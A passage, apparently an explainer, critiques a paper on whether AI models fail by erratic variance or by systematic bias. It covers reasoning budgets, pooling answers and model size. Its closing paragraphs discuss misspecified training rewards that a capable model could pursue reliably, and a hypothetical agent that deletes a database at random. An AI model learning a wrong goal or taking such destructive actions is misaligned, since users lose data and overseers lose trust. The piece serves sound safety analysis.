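But larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy, and they slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This seems to contradict the paper's main claim that models become more incoherent the longer they reason.

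The two results are compatible. Attempts in which a model gets lost tend to run long, and their scattered answers would make the longer half more incoherent even if the extra text did no harm. A larger budget gives every attempt more room to find and correct mistakes. Reasoning that runs long without a larger budget is therefore a warning sign of inconsistency, but the budget experiment gives no reason to think that extra reasoning generally causes it. The paper concludes that longer reasoning "consistently" increases incoherence, which is a stronger claim than these experiments support.

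Higher incoherence doesn't mean more error, either, because it is only a share. In this invented example, model B has half the variance of model A and a sixth of its squared bias:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Model B, average of ten answers | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.055 | 9% |

Model B has a quarter of the error but is twice as incoherent. As the last row shows, pooling answers reduces incoherence because averaging $E$ independent answers divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged. The researchers confirmed this with o4-mini on GPQA, pooling up to 32 answers at a time. Pooling therefore helps with erratic mistakes but not with mistakes the model makes every time.

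Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got bigger, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they learned the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

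Hägele and his co-authors therefore expect advanced AI's failures on complex tasks to look more often like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

One objection is that varied behaviour can serve a fixed goal. A burglar who tries a different window every night still has the same aim. These tests measure bias as the distance from a known right answer, so they would not detect an aim that a system pursued by different means each time. The researchers accept that open-ended goals are hard to measure this way.

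The paper also notes that its tasks had no serious flaw in the training objective. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model could learn to do it more reliably, and bias would then account for most of its error. The evidence therefore does not cover the case that most worries people who fear misaligned goals, and the paper concludes that work on badly specified goals becomes more important.

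Erratic failures can be as harmful as systematic ones. An agent that deletes a database at random does as much damage as one that does so deliberately, and averaging over repeated attempts can't undo the deletion. Erratic failures are also easier to miss in testing. A model that fails at random in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 test runs without failing, and testers would have to repeat those runs at every effort setting available to users.
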